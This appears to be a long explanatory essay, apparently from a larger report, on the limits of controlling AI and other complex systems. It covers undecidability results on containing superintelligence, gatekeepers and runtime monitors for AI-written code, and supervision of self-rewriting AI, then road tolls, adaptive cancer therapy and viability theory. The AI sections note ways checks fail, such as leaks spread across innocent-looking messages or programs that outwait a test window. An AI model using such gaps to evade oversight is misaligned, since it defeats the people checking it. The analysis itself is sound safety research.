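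Much therefore depends on who or what does the selecting. Dog breeders have selected for obedience for centuries. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people likewise select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and prone to flattering people rather than selfish or domineering. This answers Ellen and Landry's argument only while people control the selection, because their argument is about machines that no longer need anyone's permission. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects humans to decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing power and so which lineages grow.

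*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in between, in which people can restore failed AI systems or give more resources to those whose behaviour they prefer. Selection can then favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and behaviour that benefits the AI itself, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. Selection therefore does not always eliminate behaviour that serves people, but the result depends on how accurately people direct their help. If selfish systems often receive it too, they benefit without giving up anything to be helpful, and below a certain accuracy selection favours no helpful behaviour at all.

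## Undecidability: what cannot be proved in advance

The selection argument has no published proof, but there are proofs that some yes-or-no questions about computer programs are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every case in finite time. These proofs are the strongest formal support for the claim, because they hold even if nothing disturbs the program and the controller knows every line of it. For example, Rule 110, the row of cells from the first section, can carry out any computation, so no procedure can correctly determine, for every starting row, whether a particular pattern will ever appear.

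### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever.

Suppose somebody had written a checker that always got this right. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is "halts", the program goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", the program halts. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. (A program can get hold of its own code, for example by copying it from the computer's memory.)

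If a program halts, one can confirm this by running it and waiting. But a program that is still running after a million steps may halt at the next one, so waiting cannot confirm that a program runs forever. No other procedure can confirm it for every such program either. If one could, running it alongside the program and seeing which finished first would solve the halting problem.

### A puzzle followed by harm

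Suppose a program searches for the solution to a puzzle and, if it finds one, opens a safe that it is supposed to leave shut. The program is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution. The puzzle can be to find anything a computer can search for, including the step at which another program halts. So no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever open the safe, because that method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

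In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; preprint 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In their version, a program runs another program to the end and then runs a routine that harms people. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it, meaning stop it whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act.

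The same method proves a more general result, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem is that any property of what programs compute is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. To prove it, suppose that a program which runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, and choose some program $Q$ that has it. For any program $M$, build a new program that first runs $M$ silently and then, if $M$ halts, runs $Q$. The new program has the property if $M$ halts and lacks it if $M$ doesn't, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same proof works with a $Q$ that lacks it. The theorem covers only what programs compute, so properties of their text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, can still be decidable.

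In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an exception. Certifying this program as harmless would amount to proving the conjecture, which nobody has done, although nobody has found an exception below four billion billion.

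### Every program and any one program

The Max Planck Society announced the 2021 paper under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. They point out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

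Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER replies that designers could build even a superhuman AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER's argument is stronger, because a system that can run any program may only ever run simple, predictable ones. The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

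One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since turned out to support CSER. The busy beaver problem concerns Turing machines, which are very simple computers with a fixed table of instructions and an unlimited tape for memory. It asks how long a machine with a given number of internal states can run, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. No algorithm can answer this for every number of states. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled all the five-state cases in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines and proved for each one whether it halts. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. The longest-running machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 another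 researcher had predicted that nobody would ever prove this result.

Some particular programs do resist proof, however. Blanchard and colleagues describe six-state machines that they expect to be mathematically hard, and a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but by a theorem of Gödel's nobody can prove that from the axioms. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is true of the 748-state machine, but the hard six-state machines were found in a systematic search.

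Engineers have also verified useful programs, such as the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), seL4's proof establishes that the code does what its specification requires and never crashes. Such proofs used to be very laborious. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that seL4's 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and that verifying the kernel again after adding one feature took around a person-year of work.

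AI has made such proofs much faster to write. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a team using AI agents to verify another kernel, xv6, down to the bytes of its machine code. The kernel has 6,657 lines of source code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days, including building the logical framework from scratch. The researchers planned the proof in detail but didn't have to read it, because a proof-checking program confirmed every step.

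### What evidence can confirm

AI systems that write and run new code come closer to Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption, because nobody knows in advance which programs they will write. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper who can inspect each new program's code for as long as necessary and decides from it whether the program may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for what is allowed and one for what is forbidden, and must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

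Pérez-Acle proves what such evidence can and cannot confirm for three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, a record of the run up to that step proves the violation, but no record of a run so far can prove that the safe will stay shut.

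One way to check the second rule is to run the program twice, with a different secret each time, and compare what it publishes. If the runs publish different words in the same place, the program is leaking the secret. But runs that match so far may differ later, and if one has published a line that the other hasn't, the program may be leaking the secret or the other run may just be slower. So for some programs, no finite record settles the question either way. The third rule has a similar problem, because a request that has gone unanswered for a year may get an answer tomorrow, and a program that has answered a million requests may fail to answer the next one.

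Pérez-Acle also proves a general result: evidence can confirm every program in a category only if, for each one, some finite record of its visible actions shows that it belongs there and nothing it does later can change that. This helps anyone writing rules. Observers can confirm that a program published a signed statement before acting, but they can never confirm that it complies with a rule against leaking anything, because it could still leak something later.

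A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. For any rulebook that never certifies a harmful program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and does harm only if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the rulebook would then have certified a harmful program. So the search never ends and the program is harmless, but the rulebook doesn't certify it. This program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking procedure, and a longer rulebook would fail to certify a correspondingly longer program.

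### Time limits and finite memory

If every program must stop after an hour, the gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is right about every program can be much faster. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which it has time to do if the checker finishes before the hour is up.

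Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers by writing an opponent of this kind for each. The time limits ranged from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong about their own opponents every time.

Because real computers have finite memory, it is decidable whether one will ever open the safe, but a universal checker is still impractical. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for $2^m$ steps settles the question. But one kilobyte of memory already allows about $10^{2466}$ states, which is far too many to run through. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is right about every program of a given size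 may need on the order of $2^m$ steps, and must have at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

These are worst cases. If a program contains no instruction that could open the safe, and has no way of obtaining one, the gatekeeper can see that the program is harmless, however much memory it has.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It is enough to have a list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing the gatekeeper must refuse. If $O$ is the set of programs the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, $P$ the set of all permitted programs and $A$ the list, the condition is

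$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

Suppose the gatekeeper must admit two-line programs that store a number and return it, but may refuse any other program. A machine can recognise these programs from their text, and they never open the safe, leak a secret or fail to answer. The gatekeeper can therefore meet its obligation and admit nothing harmful by refusing everything else. But if it must admit every harmless program, $O$ equals $P$ and the impossibility result applies again.

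Pérez-Acle points to systems that already use such lists. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, and it rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof of its safety, which the recipient only has to check.

This approach also excludes useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on very small machines, for which exact answers are available. A list of machines that contain no forbidden operation included 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones.

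Alfonseca and colleagues overstate the practical consequence of their theorem when they say that deciding whether a machine is harmful will always involve an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A gatekeeper who refuses every doubtful program still makes mistakes, but only by rejecting harmless programs.

A gatekeeper can also intervene while a program runs. A monitor that blocks any attempt to open the safe makes the puzzle program harmless without determining whether the puzzle has a solution, which illustrates the first section's distinction between prediction and control. A monitor works only if it can detect the harmful step and block it before it takes effect. This is easy when the step is opening a safe, but may not be when it is a leak spread over thousands of innocent-looking messages.

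### How often random programs cause trouble

These theorems prove that difficult programs exist, but they don't show that anyone is likely to encounter one, and none gives a probability of harm. To see how common such programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The error counts exclude programs whose status remained unresolved.

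About 1.6 per cent of the programs performed the forbidden operation, usually within a few steps. A test that ran each program for eight steps caught all the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the share missed fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and 0.2 per cent with 32. With 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none.

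Longer tests didn't help as much with the secrecy rule. At 64 steps, the test wrongly failed between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length, and extending it to as many as 4,096 steps made no difference. Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly failed programs and found that each one published the same endless report at a different speed in each run, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

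The Goldbach program passed a test of a million steps. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is less than a million, failed at step 1,001.

Long delays were rare among the random programs in the simulations, but an attacker who knows how long the test runs can write a program that waits one step longer. The risk depends on who or what writes the programs, and the simulations don't estimate it for real AI systems.

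### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to programs that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed procedure turns each version of a program into the next, and sometimes turns a safe version into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status through a rewrite is itself a property of what the program computes.

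*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general procedure can certify that a proposed rewrite is a real improvement, or even reliably find an improvement in a stream of proposals that contains some. The proof constructs a proposal that is good if the checker rejects it and bad if the checker accepts it.

An algorithm can sometimes certify lasting safety for a system that never stops changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that this is possible only once the system has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. Take programs that output a single number, and call a program safe if it gives any answer. Suppose that each rewrite adds two to the number, except that a program which outputs 7 becomes one that never answers. No algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next rewrite will make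 it unsafe, because that would mean deciding which programs output 7. But if the first version outputs 8, the later ones output 10, 12, 14 and so on. They never reach 7, which easily proves that every version is safe, although the system never stops changing. This system is hardly intelligent, but it meets the theorem's conditions.

The difficulty is greater for an AI that may rewrite itself in any way. Gumbau Mezquita allows that the theorem may not apply if designers permit only a small set of changes, though this would give up some capacity for self-improvement. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The paper dismisses Rice's theorem as irrelevant to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime. This argument has the same weakness as the one from finite memory, because a limited number of events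 can still be far too many to check. But such a machine needs a proof only for the change it is about to make, and it can skip any change for which it finds no proof.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another only moves the problem up a level, because a supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do would have to be a general AI too, and would then need its own supervisor. This assumes the supervisor has to work out the other system's behaviour unaided. The program that checked the xv6 proof is far simpler than the AI agents that wrote it. A supervised AI could likewise be required to prove each change safe before making it, though it would then have to forgo any safe changes it couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorems don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

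### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check every possible AI, and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. Many neural networks already meet this condition, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers. If the input also has a fixed length of $L$ bits, one could in principle test all $2^L$ possible inputs. But even for 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion inputs a second.

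Despite the paper's title, knowing that a program always halts is not enough to settle in advance whether it is ever harmful, unless the length of its input is also limited. Suppose a program takes any even number greater than 2, however large, and outputs something harmful if that number isn't the sum of two primes. It halts on every input, but whether it is ever harmful depends on Goldbach's conjecture.

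Gumbau Mezquita objects that although one can check any single finite system, no algorithm can check a safety property across all finite systems, and checking even one may take too long. The lack of a general algorithm matters little to an engineer who intends to build only one system, unless that system can rewrite itself into others.

Melo and colleagues propose a more practical method that avoids checking all the inputs in advance. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that halts, as long as the judge also halts. The guarantee can fail if the network runs inside a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting on its own earlier outputs. The loop may never end, and a judge that checks one output at a time may miss the combined effect of several. A counter that stops the agent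 after a set number of steps ensures that it halts.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Pérez-Acle's theorems also assume that the forbidden operation is already defined. A programmer can specify exactly what counts as opening a safe, but whether publishing a recipe or selling shares harms anyone depends on facts that aren't in the program's code.

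## Influence: changing the odds without fixing the outcome

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic rarely has proof that the patient will recover, only evidence that patients recover more often with the drug than without it. Influence is a difference of this kind, between the outcomes to expect with an intervention and those to expect without it. If $Y_1$ is the outcome with the intervention and $Y_0$ the outcome without it, then

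$$\text{influence} = E[Y_1] - E[Y_0]$$

where $E$ is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose 40 per cent of patients recover without the drug and 60 per cent with it. The drug's influence is then 20 percentage points. Of 100 patients who take it, about 60 recover, but about 40 would have recovered anyway, and nobody can tell which patients owe their recovery to the drug. An intervention can also make outcomes more or less spread out without moving the average, so a full account compares the whole range of outcomes.

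The ability to influence an outcome is separate from the ability to predict it. A doctor can improve patients' chances of recovery without knowing which of them will recover. A barometer helps people predict rain, but adjusting it won't stop the rain.

Influence is also easy to confuse with luck. If six out of ten patients recover after taking the drug, that is weak evidence for it, because six or more would recover about 17 per cent of the time without it. If 60 out of 100 recover, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of at least 60 recovering without the drug is less than one in ten thousand.

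Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so researchers have to estimate one of the two outcomes. The best method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. With a single city, researchers have to use weaker comparisons. They can compare the city before and after a policy, although petrol prices may have changed in the meantime, or with other cities, which may differ in ways that matter. Occasionally a government withdraws the policy, and researchers can see whether the effect disappears.

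### Patterns without details

In a 1964 essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people can predict the general pattern of a complex phenomenon but not its details. His 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Predicting the result would require facts that nobody can collect, such as each player's attention and the state of their heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek counted such modest predictions as scientific because they can turn out to be wrong.

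Hayek didn't think statistics could make up for the missing data. Averages work for a gas because it hardly matters which particle is where. In a market, the result depends on how particular people are connected and on what each of them knows. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* finds that Hayek's position also implies that the theories may be too incomplete to yield a full explanation, even if all the data were available.

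Economists' forecasts about New York's road toll fit Hayek's description well. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from before the toll began, in which 90 per cent of economists agreed that it would substantially reduce congestion in the area it covered. Most were uncertain whether traffic would increase on the roads just outside.

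Hayek concluded that people should cultivate society as a gardener cultivates plants, by providing the right conditions, rather than shape it as a craftsman shapes an object. A toll is closer to gardening than a ban is, because it lets each driver decide whether a trip is worth the money, and the driver knows far more about that than any official. But Hayek was too pessimistic about what people can learn from numbers. Researchers can measure how much a toll changes traffic without knowing why any particular driver stayed at home, although the figure for one city may not hold in another.

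### New roads and tolls

Cities have tried to relieve congestion by building roads and by charging people to use them. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) estimated the effects of new roads, using data on interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003.

Roads and traffic affect each other, which makes the effect of roads hard to measure. If planners build roads where they expect traffic to grow, cities with more roads will have more traffic even if the roads didn't cause it. If they build roads to revive declining cities, the roads' effect will look too small. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for variation in road supply that had nothing to do with recent demand. They used a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railway lines of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. All three help predict where highways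 run today, but a railway company in 1898 could hardly have foreseen how much people would drive a century later.

In Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate, a 1 per cent increase in highway lane length leads to a 1.03 per cent increase in the distance people drive, so each lane stays about as busy as before. The standard error is 0.11, so the true figure could easily be 0.9 or 1.2. With the expedition routes alone, the estimate fell to 0.75, though with a wider margin of error. Residents drove more, businesses sent out more lorries, and people moved to cities with more roads. Little of the extra traffic came from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that providing more buses reduced driving, which makes sense if other drivers fill the space left by those who take the bus.

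Building roads greatly increases how much people drive but has almost no effect on congestion. The new trips may well be valuable to the people who make them.

A simplified example shows why a toll works differently from a new lane. Suppose a great many people would drive into a city centre as long as the trip costs them less than \$20, counting the value of their time. On a free road, traffic builds up until the trip takes \$20 worth of time. A new lane makes the trip quicker, but this attracts more drivers until the trip takes \$20 worth of time again. With a \$9 toll, traffic builds up only until the trip takes \$11 worth of time, because the toll makes up the other \$9. In reality, some people value the trip more than others, so new lanes can bring some relief and a toll brings less than this example suggests.

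Stockholm offers unusually good evidence because it introduced its congestion charge as a trial in 2006, dropped it, and brought it back in August 2007. In an interview for TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, Jonas Eliasson, an architect of the scheme, said traffic fell by 22 per cent during the trial and "almost rebounded" when it ended. After the charge returned, traffic into and out of the inner city was about 20 per cent lower than before the trial. Coincidence could explain a single fall, but it is unlikely to explain a fall, a recovery and a second fall that all match the dates of the charge.

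The effect also lasted. After allowing for outside factors, Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) found in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that it grew slightly over the first five years.

In January 2025, New York began charging most cars \$9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. According to the official figures in the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, 27 million fewer vehicles entered in the first year, a reduction of 11 per cent. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that this reduction depends on a baseline constructed from earlier counts. Its own comparison, which uses the same cameras in both years, finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, so there is no sign so far that drivers are returning in large numbers.

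It is harder to say whether the toll has made traffic faster or the air cleaner. In the table, the Google Maps figure and the comparison of pollution with other cities come from Cook and colleagues. The other two speed figures come from SparkyData. The remaining pollution results come from Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) and from a city Health Department report described in Warren's *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (2026).

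| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds in the zone, from Google Maps | Other large US cities | 11% higher |
| Speeds in the zone, from state figures | Before the toll | 4% higher |
| Yellow-taxi speeds | Earlier readings | 6.5 mph, the lowest on record |
| Fine particles in the zone's air | What weather and regional trends would predict | About 13% lower |
| Fine particles in the zone's air | Other large US cities | No detectable effect |
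| Air quality across the city | The city's own monitoring record | Little or no effect |

The speed figures don't necessarily conflict, because streets can get slower and still be faster than they would have been without the toll. If the 11 per cent applied to taxis, for example, they would have averaged about 5.9 mph without the toll. Of the three figures, only the Google Maps one estimates the toll's effect, because it compares New York with a mix of other cities weighted to match New York's speeds before the toll. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that. Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster, but the toll kept the rest away.

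In the same study, speeds also rose outside the zone, by 0.4 to 1.9 per cent for trips that never entered it, which answered the question that had divided the economists. There are so many of these trips that their small gains account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

The pollution results conflict, but a small improvement that some methods can't detect seems more likely than a large one. Columbia Climate School notes that the drop in particles closely matches the drop in vehicles. That match is suspicious because many particles come from heating, cooking and sources far outside the city. Particles would fall by the same proportion as traffic only if traffic produced nearly all of them.

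### Keeping a tumour treatable

Adaptive cancer therapy is an example of influencing a system that evolves. Doctors usually give a cancer drug at the highest tolerable dose for as long as it works. This kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones without competition. In adaptive therapy, the doctor stops the drug early and lets some sensitive cells grow back to compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients.

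Suppose resistant cells double every month when alone in the tumour, but every three months when sensitive cells crowd them. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so it would take ten months in the first case and thirty in the second. Real treatment would fall somewhere in between, because each course of the drug thins out the sensitive cells. The approach depends on sensitive cells slowing the growth of resistant ones. Otherwise, pausing the drug would only let the tumour grow.

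In 2017 Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues reported a pilot study in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. The men took abiraterone, which blocks the production of the hormones that feed the tumour. About once a month, doctors measured PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the amount of cancer. They stopped the drug when a patient's PSA had fallen to half its starting level and resumed it when the PSA returned to its starting level, so each patient's schedule depended on how his cancer responded. In ten of the first 11 patients, PSA kept falling and rising in a stable cycle. The median time before the cancer progressed was at least 27 months, and the patients used about half the standard amount of the drug.

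The 2022 update had 17 patients on adaptive therapy and compared them with 16 on continuous treatment:

| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Patients who had not progressed | 4 | 0 |

On average, the adaptive group spent 46 per cent of the time off the drug. The four patients who had not progressed had been cycling for 53 to 70 months.

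These are large differences, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the treatments. The men in the comparison group qualified for the study but chose the standard treatment. Men who volunteer for an experimental schedule may be fitter or have slower-growing cancers, and with so few patients, a few unusual cases could shift the medians considerably. The comparison was still fairer than the one in the 2017 report, which used a published figure of 16.5 months. That figure included men who had responded poorly to abiraterone, whereas the pilot accepted only men whose PSA had already halved.

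Randomised trials can settle whether the benefit is real, and researchers have set up ANZadapt for prostate cancer and ACTOv for ovarian cancer. Until such trials confirm it, the pilot is promising evidence that doctors can delay resistance, and rather better evidence that patients can take much less of the drug without obvious harm.

### Working with a system nobody commands

The American systems scientist Donella Meadows agreed that complex systems can't be fully controlled. In her essay *Dancing With Systems*, she wrote that you can make one do exactly what you want "only temporarily, at best". But she thought people could still do a lot. She advised watching how a system behaves before disturbing it, then taking small steps, monitoring constantly, and using the results to decide when to change course.

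In an earlier essay, *Leverage Points*, she ranked twelve places to intervene in a system. Numbers such as tax rates and safety standards came near the bottom, because changing them seldom changes how a system behaves. Feedback loops, the flow of information and the rules ranked higher, and the system's goals and the beliefs behind them higher still. She based the ranking on experience rather than measurement, but Swedish road charges fit it quite well. In *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017) found that traffic responded less, for a given percentage change in price, when the authorities raised the charges than when they first introduced them. According to *Swedish congestion charges*, Stockholm raised its peak charge by 75 per cent in 2016. Introducing a charge adds a rule, while raising it only changes a number. A simpler explanation, though, is that the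 drivers who could most easily give up their trips had already done so.

Meadows preferred policies that adjust themselves. She admired President Jimmy Carter's proposal, which Congress never passed, for a petrol tax that would rise with the share of oil the United States imported and fall to zero if imports stopped. Nobody would have needed to know the right rate in advance.

Measurements have to be frequent relative to how fast the system changes. Monthly PSA tests are enough for a tumour that takes many months to regrow, but useless for a bacterial infection that can kill within days. Delay leaves errors uncorrected and can also make them worse. Meadows complained that when Dartmouth College moved control of office thermostats to a central computer, the temperature in her office swung more widely. She had to telephone someone across campus, who responded hours or days later and often overcorrected.

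It also helps if people can reverse what they do. Stockholm could end its trial, and a doctor can resume a drug, so a mistake lasts a few months and people learn from it. A city that builds a motorway can't easily remove it, and may need decades to find out how much traffic it attracted. Releasing a foreign species to control a pest is even harder to reverse, because the species may spread too far for anyone to remove.

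Influence lasts longest when the system's own adaptation reinforces it. Drivers who respond to a toll by taking the train help the city reduce traffic, but if they respond to a new lane by driving more, they defeat its purpose. In adaptive therapy, competition between cells helps the doctor control the tumour. But adaptation follows the incentives people face, including any exceptions. Stockholm exempted cars that ran on alternative fuels from its congestion charge until the end of 2008, and Börjesson and colleagues found that the exemption substantially increased their sales. Cleaner cars were welcome, but they took up as much road as any others. In New York, taxis and ride-hailing cars can pay a small fee per trip instead of the daily charge. SparkyData found that weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while those by taxis and other hired cars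 rose by 2 per cent.

Good incentives can also make reported results look better than the real ones. Meadows describes a 1986 US law that made companies report their chemical emissions. Newspapers published lists of the worst local polluters, and within two years of the first publication, reported emissions had fallen by 40 per cent without fines or required cuts. She credits the publicity, which probably did matter. But the companies supplied the figures themselves, and without an estimate of what emissions would have been otherwise, nobody can say how much of the fall the law caused.

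### No limit on the worst case

Even if these conditions hold perfectly, influence doesn't limit how bad an outcome can be. Suppose a toll cuts the average delay per trip in a city from 20 minutes to 15. Since a delay can't be less than zero, at most one trip in ten can be delayed by 150 minutes or more, or the average would be higher than 15. This limits how often very long delays occur but not how long they can last, so a driver could still be stuck behind a collapsed bridge all night.

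An intervention can improve the bad outcomes as well as the average and still not guarantee any particular result. Cook and colleagues found that New York's toll made extreme delays less common, but it can't rule them out. In the prostate cancer pilot, the median time before patients got worse was 33.5 months, so half got worse sooner, and the doctors could not promise any of them even a year. That may be acceptable when the alternative is worse, as it was for these men, but it is not enough for someone who has to keep a reservoir from overflowing, where a single failure could flood a town. That person needs a safe set, a range of water levels that the available gates and spillways can always maintain, as long as floods are no bigger than the designers assumed.

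## Bounding: keeping a system within limits

A reservoir operator can't choose the exact water level on a given day, because nobody controls the rain. But the town below is safe as long as the water stays below the top of the dam, and many different sequences of rain and release keep it there. A controller may therefore be able to guarantee that a system stays within a set of states, even when disturbances make it impossible to guarantee the system's path through them.

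### A worked example

Take a deviation that grows by half at each step. The controller sees it and can correct it by up to 3, and then a disturbance adds up to 1 in either direction:

$$x_{n+1} = 1.5\,x_n + u_n + w_n, \qquad |u_n| \le 3, \quad |w_n| \le 1$$

Here $x_n$ is the deviation, $u_n$ the correction and $w_n$ the disturbance. For example, holding a band of 2 means keeping the deviation between −2 and 2 forever, wherever in that range it starts and whatever the disturbances are.

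The controller can't keep the system within a band narrower than 1, because even if it cancels the deviation completely, the next disturbance can move the system by 1.

The controller can keep the deviation within any limit from 1 to 4. A deviation of 2 grows to 3, which the controller cancels, leaving only the new disturbance. A deviation of 4 grows to 6, the controller reduces it to 3, and the new disturbance raises it to at most 4.

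The controller can't hold a wider band. A deviation of 4.2 grows to 6.3, the controller reduces it to 3.3, and a disturbance may then push it to 4.3. If the disturbances keep pushing outwards, the excess over 4 grows by half at each step, and after six steps the deviation is above 6. From there it grows even without a disturbance. The controller might recover from 4.2 if the disturbances are milder, but it can't guarantee that.

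The controller doesn't determine the system's path within the band. Two copies of the system with the same controller and the same starting point will soon be in different places. The controller can guarantee that neither will ever pass 4, but it couldn't keep either of them at exactly 0.5.

Stronger disturbances narrow the range of bands the controller can hold from both ends. If the largest disturbance is $W$, the range runs from $W$ to $6 - 2W$. When $W$ is 2, the controller can hold only a band of exactly 2, and when $W$ is above 2, it cannot hold any. With disturbances of 2.5, four outward pushes in a row take the deviation from zero to beyond 6, even though the controller's strongest correction is larger than any single disturbance. The controller has to cancel the last disturbance after it has grown by half, so it needs 1.5 times the strength of the largest one. If it could measure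 each disturbance before acting, it could hold a band for any $W$ up to 3.

### Safe sets

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, the general mathematics of this kind of problem, from 1976 onwards. As Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) explain in *Viability Theory*, the method starts with the limits a system must stay within and works backwards to find the starting states from which it can do so. These states form the viability kernel. The safe sets in this report must also withstand disturbances, which Aubin and his colleagues handle by planning for the worst case.

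A safe set can be much smaller than the set of acceptable states. In the worked example, the safe set ends at a deviation of 4 even if any deviation up to 5 is acceptable. Similarly, a car travelling at 20 metres a second towards a wall 30 metres away is still in an acceptable state, because it hasn't hit anything. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres a second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it is already outside the safe set. An alarm that sounds only when the system reaches an unacceptable state is therefore too late.

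*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake and the farms around it. The limits are that the lake must not become eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) and that farming must remain sustainable. If the system starts inside the viability kernel, some policy can keep it within both limits indefinitely. If it starts outside, even the strictest policy breaks one of them, so people have to change the limits or work out how to recover after crossing them.

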